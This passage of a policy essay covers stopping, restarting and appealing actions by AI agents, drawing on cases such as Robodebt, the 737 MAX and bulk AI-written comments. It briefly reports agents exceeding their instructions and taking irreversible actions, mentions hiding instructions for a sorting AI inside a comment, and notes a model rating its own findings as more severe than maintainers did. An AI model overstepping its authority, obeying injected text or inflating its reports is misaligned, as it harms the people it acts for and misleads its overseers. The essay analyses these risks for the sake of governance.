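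In practice, the AI arbitrator is a drafting assistant, and a human still decides the case. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* advertises cost savings of 35% to 45% and decisions that arrive 20% to 25% sooner. But Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the arbitrator had not issued an award as of March 2026, so there was no record of results to check. Even if the time savings are real, a 60-day case would take at least 45 days, which may be useful in a building dispute but is far too slow for a running agent.

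### Capture, and who answers for a mistake

A fast reviewer has little time to hear objections, so any bias it has matters more. A reviewer is captured when it serves the interests of a party it is supposed to judge. A futures exchange, for example, has an interest in certifying contracts that earn it fees. In domain-name cases, the trademark holder chooses which approved provider hears the complaint, which gives providers a reason to favor trademark holders.

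AI reviewers could have the same problem if the company that sells an agent also sells the service that checks it. Blycha and colleagues argue that AI developers should not own or run the legal infrastructure for their own agents. However, AULA would let an organization run the system that holds its own agents' legal records, and would require impartiality only if a contract makes that system decide for both sides. For stops that affect outsiders, it would be safer to assign cases at random among approved reviewers and pay them the same fee whatever they decide. Publishing how often a later body reverses each reviewer would help expose favoritism and rubber-stamping.

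Troutman notes that the human arbitrator remains responsible for an AI-assisted award. This gives the parties someone to hold accountable if the award is wrong, but it is fair only if the arbitrator has enough time and information to disagree with the AI's draft. A duty officer who has three minutes to approve an AI's recommendation could take the blame for a decision they barely influenced.

AULA ties each agent to a legal person, which makes it easier to find the organization responsible. Chaffer and colleagues look instead to maritime law, which can hold a ship itself liable when its owners are distant or unknown. A court can seize and sell a ship, but an AI agent usually owns nothing of value. Treating an agent like a ship would therefore do little to compensate an unpaid supplier unless the agent came with insurance or a deposit.

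Another difficulty, according to LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, is that an employer is normally liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee broke a legal duty, and an AI agent has no legal duties to break. Courts could ask whether a person who did the same thing would have broken the law. LawAI thinks this comparison will become strained as agents do things no person could, such as dealing with hundreds of people at once or erasing their own memories. LawAI proposes giving agents legal duties without legal rights, so that courts could hold their owners liable in the usual way.

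Liability also affects how a reviewer decides. If the hospital group's bank had to repay every bad payment it released but owed nothing for the good payments it held, its reviewers would hold nearly everything. The security that an applicant provides for a restraining order discourages this kind of overcaution, because it can be used to compensate the restrained party if the order was wrong. British banks face a similar but smaller cost when they delay a payment on suspicion of fraud.

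## Ending a hold, hearing appeals and repairing harm

Stopping an agent leaves jobs half finished and does not repair the harm it has already done. None of the 40 AI laws, standards and policies that Perez examined fully explains what to preserve after a stop or when the system may run again. They almost entirely neglect staged returns like the one that brought Anthropic's models back in June and July 2026. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would at least make companies keep the model and its records.

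### From the stop to the restart

If the hospital group stops its purchasing fleet, staff should first copy the agents' logs, instructions and memory, and note the exact version of the model. Resetting a faulty agent to get it working may erase the only evidence of what went wrong. Staff then need to take over unfinished jobs, starting with drug orders that have no confirmed supplier, because these can't wait for an investigation.

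Investigators can then look for the cause. If the agents had misread a new invoice layout, correcting the wrong account numbers would not stop them from misreading the next invoice with that layout. After the repair, the group should test the agents on the invoices they got wrong and on similar ones they have never seen.

Restarting a few agents first provides further evidence of whether the repair worked. If the 2% fault were still present, there would be only a 5% chance of 149 correct payments in a row. Ten agents make that many payments in two and a half hours, and would misdirect only about $600 in that time if the repair had failed. If the repair had only reduced the fault to 0.2%, the group would need about 1,500 payments to have the same 95% chance of seeing an error, which would take ten agents 25 hours or 100 agents two and a half. Restarting ten agents, then 100, then all 1,000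 lets the group look for rarer faults without risking the whole fleet at once.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

The Boeing 737 MAX case is a well-documented example of these steps. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. According to Flying (2020), software called MCAS forced each plane's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor, and neither crew could overcome it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft for 20 months. The dates below come mainly from the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020).

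| Date | Step | Evidence or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| March 13, 2019 | Grounding | Wreckage and satellite data suggested that the crashes were similar |
| After the grounding | Investigation | The FAA and others identified seven safety issues |
| November 2019 to August 2020 | Tests of software failures | Boeing's new design used two flight computers at once |
| December 2019 | Tests of crew workload | Crews from four airlines took part |
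| June to September 2020 | Software audits | Auditors checked that the code contained the safety requirements |
| Late June 2020 | Certification flights | Results were satisfactory in every condition flown |
| September 21, 2020 | End of public comments on the design | Anyone could object to the proposed changes |
| September 22, 2020 | End of training trials | Regulators from the US, Brazil, Canada and Europe tried the training with pilots from around the world |
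| November 2, 2020 | End of public comments on training | Anyone could object to the new minimum requirements |
| November 17, 2020 | Design approval | Experts with no role in the original certification delivered their final report |
| November 18, 2020 | End of the grounding order | The FAA ordered changes to existing aircraft |

The planes returned to service gradually. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required US airlines to modify each existing plane before it flew again, train pilots and carry out maintenance. The FAA also had to approve each airline's training program, as AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020) reported, and the agency itself inspected every plane built during the grounding. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. ends Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes* (2020) reported that Boeing planned to monitor all MAX flights around the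 clock.

The FAA took public comments twice during the grounding, although notice and comment seems badly suited to an emergency. It had time to do so because parked planes do not endanger passengers. The delay burdened Boeing and the airlines, which by the end had 391 MAX aircraft in storage and roughly 450 more built but undelivered, according to FlightGlobal (2020). A regulator that has stopped a dangerous AI agent can likewise take its time over the restart, provided the people who depended on the agent have a substitute. Airlines had other planes, and the hospital group would need enough clerks to place its urgent orders.

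### Acting first and holding the hearing later

The US Constitution requires due process when the government deprives anyone of property or liberty, but a hearing does not always have to come first. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (Powell, 1976). George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his medical records and a questionnaire. He argued that they owed him a hearing before the payments stopped.

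Justice Lewis Powell's opinion for the Court weighs three things:

- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost. Officials had given him a chance to reply in writing, and the decision depended mostly on doctors' reports, so the Court thought a hearing would add little. He could also recover all his missed payments if he won later, though appeals at the time took more than a year. In an earlier case, the Court had required a hearing before welfare was cut off, because people who lose welfare may have nothing to live on while they wait. Justice William Brennan dissented, pointing out that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure.

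For the hospital group, the test would probably allow a stop before a hearing. The fault costs $24,000 an hour, so ten days of hearings with the fleet still running would cost $5.76 million. The evidence is mainly bank records and logs, which officials can assess on paper. A quick phone call to the group might still prevent a mistake, for instance if all the new payees were due to a newly opened hospital.

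But the group would lose about $6,000 for every hour its agents were stopped by mistake, and unlike Eldridge, it could not count on recovering its losses. It therefore has a stronger case for a fast hearing than he did. The test binds only the government, so if a bank or an AI developer suspends the agents, the group's rights depend mostly on its contract.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988) suggests how long the wait could be. A regulator had suspended a bank president after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements. The law gave him a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within 60 days of the hearing. The Court unanimously accepted this timetable, partly because the indictment made a baseless suspension unlikely and partly because a rushed decision could also hurt him.

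A ninety-day wait would cost the hospital group about $13 million. There is also less protection against a baseless emergency stop, because no grand jury examines an AI agent beforehand. A hearing within one day and a decision within three days would limit the cost of a mistaken stop to $432,000. A longer wait would be easier to defend if an independent body, such as the group's bank, had already confirmed the fault.

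A court has already applied the *Mathews* test to an AI company. In early 2026, after a public dispute over limits on military use, the US government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic would probably succeed in showing that the government had denied it due process. She blocked the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, but several agencies had already dropped its products. A successful appeal may also fail to end a stop if the government imposed it under two powers and the appeal covers only one. Lawyers disagreed about whether Lin's order covered another designation under a separate statute, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Breaking Defense (2026) that, on one reading, Anthropic was in much the same position as before the ruling.

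### When a court finds a stop too broad

A court can also block a stop because it covers too much. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, the US Interior Department suspended all drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. Companies that supply ships and services to the rigs sued. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2010), Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on June 22, 25 days after it began.

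Feldman accepted that a well-reasoned suspension could have been lawful. But the department had not explained why all 33 rigs with permits were dangerous, or considered suspending each one only until it met the new safety rules. Its supporting report discussed risks at depths greater than 1,000 feet, yet the ban applied from 500 feet. The report also implied that outside experts had endorsed the blanket moratorium, but eight of them publicly disagreed with it.

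"Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Feldman asked. The environmental group Earthjustice made a similar comparison in *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, arguing that the government could reasonably ground a fleet after a crash. Nine years later, the 737 MAX showed that airplanes can all be dangerous if they share a design. Feldman may have been too quick to dismiss evidence of a shared weakness. In one study, devices that cut the pipe in an emergency had failed on three of the six rigs tested. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) objected that the ruling ignored the emergency. The U.S. government (2010) argued that it needed the six months to put safety measures in place.

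A regulator that wanted to stop every hospital's purchasing agents because of one faulty fleet would need to answer Feldman's question, which it could do by showing that the fleets share a model version or a tool for reading invoices. Without such evidence, it should suspend only the faulty fleet and inspect the others.

The moratorium also shows that a stop can harm businesses and workers who didn't cause the problem. None of the companies that sued had caused the explosion. They employed more than 11,875 people, and some had already lost contracts. A federal estimate later that year put the temporary job losses at 8,000 to 12,000.

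After the companies won, an appeals court refused on July 8 to reinstate the moratorium, but the department issued a new one four days later and kept it until October. Feldman held the department in contempt for this, according to ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011), though an appeals court later reversed the finding. A law on stopping AI agents should require new evidence before an agency can replace an order that a court has blocked.

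### Why individual appeals did not stop Robodebt

Unlike the drilling companies, people with small claims against an automated system usually have neither lawyers nor much money at stake, as Australia's Robodebt scheme showed.

From 2015, the Australian government used software to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. The software took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly over the period the records covered. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then had no income and claimed benefits for the other half. The software would calculate an income of A$500 for every fortnight, making it look as if the student had hidden earnings while on benefits. Unless the student could explain the discrepancy, the government would demand money back.

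Australia's Robodebt scheme had no proper legal basis for the way it calculated debts. In the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion at least, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

People could appeal to a tribunal, and many won. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) counts 431 decisions from 2016 to 2022 that questioned the averaging method and about 114 that accepted it. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled the method unlawful. The government accepted the result for that person and kept using the method on everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so later claimants could not cite them. An internal recommendation in May 2018 was not to appeal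 one loss, because an appeal would put the method "squarely into the public arena".

Each victory therefore helped only one person, and few people appealed. Carney told the University of Sydney (2023) that the tribunal had dealt with 0.05% of the unlawful debts. Officials did not follow the rulings closely either. The tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year, about 33 for each of the 400 staff in the appeals branch, and a former manager of the branch testified that staff could not read them all (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023).

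The practice continued for two years and eight months after Carney's ruling. If the government collected the A$751 million at an even pace, it took in about A$460 million during that time. The true figure is probably higher, because the online system did not open until September 2016.

Deanna Amato's case in the Federal Court ended the scheme. The government had avoided a ruling in an earlier case by canceling the claimant's debt. It dropped Amato's debt too, but she still had a claim for interest on money it had taken, so her case went ahead. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averaging alone, and later that month it conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful.

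In 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million. It then paid A$112 million to settle a class action. Documents revealed in a public inquiry led to a new settlement in June 2026, worth another A$475 million. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. The last payments are due in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

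### Making one ruling count for everyone

Suppose the hospital group's agents wrongly deduct a $15 late-delivery penalty from 5,760 invoices. At Robodebt's rate of appeal, only about three of these deductions would reach a tribunal. Few suppliers would hire a lawyer over $15, even though the group would keep $86,400 it wasn't owed.

A test case can settle the legal question for everyone. In Australia, the president of a new tribunal can send an important case to a senior panel. The government must take part, and most other tribunal members must take the panel's decision into account in similar cases. The tribunal must also publish its significant rulings and report systemic problems to ministers. Kyrou believes these powers and duties would have led the tribunal to address Robodebt by March 2017.

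However, the panel's decisions do not formally bind later cases, and Kyrou acknowledges that the government could avoid a decision by settling. For AI agents, a stronger rule would let the panel decide the legal question even after the operator has settled with the person who raised it. Otherwise the operator can pay to settle the strongest cases and keep using the same method.

The law could also suspend a disputed practice during an appeal. But as Powell foresaw in *Mathews*, nearly everyone will appeal if their payments continue until the appeal is decided. It would be better to suspend a practice after several independent rulings against it. After the third ruling, for example, the operator would have to stop the practice until a senior panel ruled on it. This would protect people who never appealed without rewarding weak claims.

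Once a ruling is final, the operator should find and correct all the similar cases itself. This is much easier with software than with paper files. If the group's records show which rule produced each deduction, one search could find all 5,760, and the group could refund them without waiting for anyone to apply. AULA, the system of machine-checked legal rules that Blycha and colleagues propose, would keep records of this kind.

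### Undoing completed acts

Financial markets can sometimes cancel a trade after the fact. After the flash crash of May 2010, American exchanges canceled trades at prices at least 60% away from the level just before the worst of the fall. An investor who had sold at 59% below that level got no relief. A trader who had bought shares at a very low price and quickly resold them could have the purchase canceled but still have to deliver the shares. The exchanges chose the cutoff only after the crash, and some trading firms told investigators that they had pulled back during it partly because they feared cancellations. The exchanges later set clearer thresholds in advance.

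The exchanges were much less generous to Knight Capital in 2012, canceling its trades in only six stocks. The traders on the other side had done nothing wrong, and canceling everything would have moved Knight's losses to them. Agents that deal directly with each other have no exchange to make such decisions, so their owners' contracts should specify which errors cancel a deal and who decides.

Some payments are much easier to reverse than others. An American business usually has five banking days to try to reverse a mistaken transfer made through ACH, the network that handles most payroll. Wire transfers and instant payments are normally final. Even a reversible payment may be lost if the recipient has emptied the account. The hospital group could pay all new suppliers through ACH, which is slower but would preserve a chance of recovery with little downside.

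Escrow is more reliable because a third party holds the money until the buyer confirms everything is in order. But holding all of the group's payments for three days would tie up $86.4 million at any given time. At 5% interest, that would cost suppliers $4.3 million a year, which is more than the group would lose from two 48-hour faults. Using escrow only for new payees would tie up about $2.6 million and cost about $130,000 a year, which looks worthwhile unless the group can already detect faults quickly.

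Insurance can compensate victims, but it doesn't undo the harm. Blycha and colleagues warn that if the law held companies liable for their agents even without fault (strict liability), many could not manage the risk without insurance. Such insurance is difficult to provide because a fault in one popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. Lawsuits can cover some of what insurance doesn't, but they are slow. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other alleged incidents in November 2026, four months after the attack.

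People harmed by wrongful stops also need compensation. If the regulator paid it from its own budget, officials might wait too long to stop an agent, since the regulator would pay for every mistaken stop but gain nothing from the losses that a correct one prevents. A fund financed by a small levy on agent operators would avoid this. It should cover operators, suppliers and others who depended on the agents, but not operators who caused the false alarm by hiding their records.

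### Acts that nobody can undo

Compensation cannot undo some harm. The table shows what repair can achieve for several kinds of act, and which earlier control would help most.

| Act | Possible repair | What remains | Control before the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdirecting a payment | Recall, escrow or insurance | Money that the recipient has already moved | A delay for new payees |
| Deleting records | Restoring a backup | Loss of anything newer than the backup | Backups that the agent cannot reach |
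| Publishing patients' records | Taking down the page | Copies that other people have made | No access, or approval by a person |
| Ordering the wrong treatment | Medical care and compensation | Injury or death | Approval by a clinician |
| Sending a false debt notice | Withdrawal and a refund | Distress, and decisions made under pressure | A human check of the evidence |

Robodebt belongs in the last row. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the 2026 settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death. A refund cannot repair these harms. Under the slower process used before the scheme, officials reviewed suspicious cases by hand and often asked employers for information before accusing anyone.

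Blycha and colleagues argue that companies can no longer call such harm unforeseeable, because agents have exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions in published incidents. In their view, a responsible director could not approve an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority. Courts have not settled how far that duty extends, but the reasoning is sound for acts like those in the lower rows of the table.

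A faster response may be worth very little for acts like publishing patient records. Stopping an agent after a patient's records have been online for four minutes does almost nothing for the patient, so the group should spend its money on keeping the agents away from the records.

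## Keeping comment periods and courts usable when agents file in bulk

Comment periods, complaint offices and courts are open to nearly everyone, and AI agents can easily use them. Writing a letter to a government agency used to take at least as long as reading one. Now an agent can write thousands of letters for almost nothing, but officials still have to read them one at a time.

Even honest filings can overwhelm a regulator. Suppose the hospital group's agents file a complaint whenever a supplier delivers late, and this happens with 1% of the 6,000 purchases they make each hour. That makes 1,440 complaints a day. If an official spends 20 minutes on each, the regulator needs 60 people working eight-hour shifts to handle this one group's complaints. At $45 an hour, those staff cost the regulator $21,600 a day, while the group spends $72 a day if each complaint costs five cents to write and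 send.

### Fake comments before and after chatbots

The best-known flood of fake comments came before modern chatbots. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on whether to repeal net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging for faster delivery. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021).

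Broadband for America, which represents internet providers, paid for over 8.5 million of the fake comments. The Republic's *NY AG* reports a cost of $4.2 million, or about 49 cents per comment. Investigators found no evidence that the internet providers knew of the fraud, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). On the other side, a single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million fake comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

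The fake comments probably did not decide the outcome, because the FCC's chairman already favored repeal and agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments in comments, not count them. But the fakes made the comments as a whole nearly useless as evidence of public opinion.

The number of comments may have mattered more in a recent case. In June 2025, the board of the air-quality agency for greater Los Angeles voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Staff had worked on the rules for nearly two years and expected them to prevent almost 2,500 early deaths. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that more than 20,000 opposing comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy. The board usually gets at most a handful of comments on an item, and agency insiders thought the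 volume almost certainly influenced the vote.

The board had other reasons to reject the rules, including a federal prosecutor's threat of a legal challenge. It is also unclear how CiviClick used AI or how many of the comments were fake. The agency contacted about 175 listed senders, according to Planning Magazine, but only five replied, of whom two said they had sent their comments and three said they had not. Even if those five were typical, the share of fakes could be from about 15% to 95%. The consultant behind the campaign says it made voicing concerns easier for residents. In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, as CleanTechnica (2026) reported.

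AI probably changes the wording of these campaigns more than their size, since campaigns were already sending millions of comments in 2017. Older campaigns often sent the same letter thousands of times, so staff could set the copies aside. CiviClick's tools can write a different letter for each sender.

### The cost of missing one objection

An agency cannot safely read only a sample of the comments, because it must answer every significant one before its rule is final. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to suspend an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule while the lawsuit continued, because the agency had probably not given one objection a reasonable answer. The rule ordered industry in 23 states to cut pollution that drifts into other states. Commenters had questioned whether the EPA's cost calculations would still hold if some states dropped out, and court rulings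 then took 12 states out of the plan, at least for a time.

*Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a case about a large volume of coordinated comments. But the majority relied on a single objection, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett's dissent argued that nobody had raised it clearly enough. An agency that receives 20,000 letters therefore has to find a good objection, even if only one letter raises it, before an opponent's lawyers do.

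Cohen and colleagues also warn that well-funded groups use comments to prepare for lawsuits. An agent could write them hundreds of technical objections, each needing an expert's reply. The agency can't dismiss an objection just because a machine wrote it, so this may be a greater danger than fake public opinion.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

For about two decades, people without lawyers brought or defended roughly 11% of US federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that this share reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number in which both sides had lawyers hardly changed. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on a random sample of complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and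 18% of those from early 2026.

The growth is concentrated in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a clear account of the facts. It is almost absent from patent and securities cases. This pattern suggests AI is a cause but doesn't prove it. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points out in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that consumer debts and defaults have also risen.

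Each case also creates more work. By mid-2025, a case without a lawyer on one or both sides produced 23.3 docket entries, such as motions and orders, in its first 180 days, up 38%. Because the number of these cases also grew, their total entries per court rose 158%. Entries in cases with lawyers on both sides rose 23%. Courts still resolve about the same share of cases within 180 days as they did before the pandemic, so the extra work has not yet caused longer waits.

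Opponents bear some of the cost. Employment suits by people without lawyers rose 49% in 2025, according to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers (Strom, 2026, *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*).

AI has not made these plaintiffs more likely to win. They lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) compared recent complaints with and without signs of AI drafting. Those with signs of AI drafting cited more legal authorities, but 61.1% were dismissed, versus 53.6% of the others.

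Shah and Levy, by contrast, found little change in how cases end. The two results are compatible. Cohen-Sasson estimates that AI accounts for about 14% of the complaints in that comparison, which would raise the overall dismissal rate by only about one percentage point.

More people can also benefit even when the percentages stay stable. Early settlements in cases without lawyers rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Plaintiffs usually get something from a settlement, so AI may be helping several hundred more people each quarter obtain money or a change they would not otherwise have sought.

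### What software flaws show about a backlog

Software security has the best measurements of what happens when machines write reports that people have to act on. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and anyone can report a flaw to them. More than 100,000 flaws had been publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*), compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searches.

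Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that share has stayed steady. When the total doubles to 100,000, defenders have to find about 1,400 exploited flaws among them, up from about 670.

The US standards agency NIST used to try to analyze every recorded security flaw, but in April it announced that it would analyze only those that met certain criteria. It still lists the others but labels them "Not Scheduled", according to MeriTalk. Other agencies could copy this approach, because it keeps every report on the public record and lets senders see which ones are waiting.

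Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to the company's AI models, provides a more detailed count. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's breakdown of the ledger as of November 2.

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
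|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Only about 4% of the reported flaws are marked fixed, but a public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows that maintainers have released fixes for 629, or about 12%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the larger figure includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report. He also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its critique with an advertisement. Even at 12%, reports are arriving much faster than fixes.

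The count does not show that maintainers are slow, because many of the reports were less than two months old. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that about 63% of the entries were added to the ledger after early September. Some reports also don't deserve a fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports. He rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had not finished assessing nine.

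The ledger also omits flaws that large companies find and fix in their own products. Early in the project, Anthropic said that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. The ledger also doesn't measure the full surge in reported flaws, because VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 of those recorded in the year, about 0.5%.

The count does show what happens when recipients have to do the checking. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step". Well over half the reports it sent to maintainers, 3,225 in all, had not gone through the same independent check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for everything. This shifted the work of checking from a well-funded company to people who are often unpaid.

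Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that checks each flaw and prepares proof before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Cornelißen has a stake in this comparison, and 15 projects are a small sample, but the result supports making senders do more of the checking.

### Identity checks, fees and deposits

The Los Angeles agency is considering human verification for all comments. Requiring senders to click an emailed link would catch many comments filed in people's names without their knowledge, but an AI agent can open email accounts and click the links itself. Checking government ID is harder to get around, but it would deter comments from workers who fear their employers and immigrants who fear the authorities. It also wouldn't stop a campaign from recruiting 20,000 real people and writing their letters for them, which is usually lawful.

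A commenter's identity matters most when officials treat the number of comments as a sign of public opinion. It does not matter who sent a comment that points out a mistake in a cost calculation.

A fee makes the sender share the cost again, but it affects senders unequally. A $1 fee would have raised the broadband campaign's bill from $4.2 million to about $12.7 million, which a national industry could probably afford. The college student would have owed $7.7 million. The fee would also have put off many genuine commenters. Fees may also fail to prevent a surge in filings. Suing in federal court costs $405, and the number of cases without lawyers still rose by almost 80%, though some of those plaintiffs won't have paid, since courts can waive the fee for people who can't afford it.

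A deposit that applies only to heavy users would be fairer. Suppose the regulator lets everyone file ten complaints a year for free, then requires a $15 deposit for each additional one, refunded if the complaint has merit. Few patients would pay anything. The hospital group would deposit $21,600 a day, and if each complaint took 30 days to resolve, the regulator would be holding $648,000 of its money at any time. The group could still pursue its real grievances but would have a reason to check each complaint before filing it.

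The group could avoid the deposit by spreading its complaints across hundreds of subsidiaries or invented customers, so the regulator would need to know who owns each account. The regulator also shouldn't keep deposits on failed complaints, or it would profit from rejecting them.

### Shortening and sorting the pile

Length limits work well against a single bloated filing. US federal appeals courts, for example, usually limit a main brief to 13,000 words. But length limits don't cap the number of filings, so an agent can split one long document into 20 short ones. A tight limit could also exclude the data behind a good technical objection. Agencies could instead require every long comment to start with a one-page list of its points. An agent can write this list in seconds, but people without an agent might need help.

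Staff can also group duplicates. This was easy when campaigns used form letters, but now staff have to group comments by argument instead of wording. If 20,000 letters contain 12 distinct arguments, the agency can write 12 answers. But staff or software might group an unusual objection with a common one that it resembles. The agency would then answer only the common one, which could leave it in the same position as the EPA.

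AI can sort the letters while people check a sample. The sample helps an agency estimate how often the AI makes common errors, but it is unlikely to reveal the rare errors the agency most needs to catch, such as missing an important objection that only one letter raises. Suppose ten of the 20,000 letters each contain such an objection, and the AI has a 10% chance of missing any given one. The chance that it misses at least one is 65%. If staff then read 1,000 of the letters it set aside, they have only about a 5% chance of seeing any particular objection it missed.

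The sorter also can't rely on the sender to say what is important. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A sender could also hide instructions to the sorting program in a comment.

Sometimes the best solution is to hire more readers. At five minutes a letter, ten people could read all 20,000 in about a month. Reading the FCC's 22 million would take more than 900 people a full year, so an agency facing that many has little choice but to use AI. The agency could then publish the list of arguments the AI found and give commenters two weeks to point out any that were missing, citing the page of their original comment. This would add a short delay, but the AI's work would be checked by people who know what they wrote.

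### Random panels

An agency that wants to know what the public thinks could ask a random panel instead of counting comments. If the Los Angeles agency had paid 500 randomly chosen residents to study the proposed rules and vote, the result would have had a margin of error of about four percentage points. A company could not have changed the result by sending another 20,000 letters, though it could still have tried to influence the panelists through advertising or direct contact. The panel would have been less representative if many of the people chosen had declined.

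Panels are bad at finding facts that only a few people know. If 1,000 people in a region of ten million know about a problem with a rule, a panel of 500 has only about a 5% chance of including any of them. An installer who knows that a certain heater won't fit in older apartments needs a way to tell the agency without being chosen for the panel, so panels should supplement open comment rather than replace it. US agencies generally could not replace open comment unless Congress changed the law.

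### The right to petition and the people AI helps

The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, but the Supreme Court held in 1984 that officials have no constitutional duty to listen or respond. The duty to answer comments comes mainly from statutes and the decisions interpreting them, so Congress could state explicitly that agencies need to answer each argument only once. Access to the courts has stronger protection. In 1971, for instance, the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not deny people a divorce because they could not afford the court fees.

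Limits on AI-assisted lawsuits would probably affect many people who have never sued before. Cohen-Sasson found that AI-flagged complaints were substantially more likely than others to come from first-time filers, which suggests that a few habitual litigants are not behind the growth in filings. But the growth does not closely match the low-income groups that advocates of wider access to justice usually have in mind, so some of the new plaintiffs may have been able to afford a lawyer.

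Some courts ban AI in filings, while others require people to certify that they have checked their briefs for accuracy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. Certification is the better rule because it makes filers responsible for checking and still lets them use AI. A ban would do more harm to someone who has no other help than to a company with a team of lawyers. Courts could also use software to confirm that each cited case exists before a clerk accepts the filing.

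Shah and Levy suggest expanding the courts' capacity instead. Judges could use AI more, magistrate judges could take more of the simple cases, or Congress could create a lower court that relies mostly on AI to sort the simplest ones. Any of these would be better than turning people away. But a badly written complaint can contain a valid claim, so a plaintiff whose case the AI rejects should be able to have a judge read the complaint.

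## Revising rules faster without losing what delay protects

Even an agency that can cope with bulk comments may take years to change a rule. Much of the regulation of AI agents would set numbers, such as how long a payment must be held or how many messages an account can send in an hour, and regulators will probably get some of those numbers wrong the first time.

### How long a rule takes

The usual estimate is that a US rule takes about four years to make. This is the average for the 16 rules that GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) examined in detail, which took from about one year to nearly 14. The estimate is now 17 years old and rests on a small sample, yet Cohen and colleagues, who proposed a faster system in 2025, cite it as the time rulemaking takes now.

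Later estimates are mostly shorter. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, from an advocacy group that favors stronger regulation, puts the average for economically significant rules at 2.4 years, though rules finished in 2015 took 3.4 years. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* reports a median of 13 months. These studies cover different rules, so they don't show that the process has sped up.

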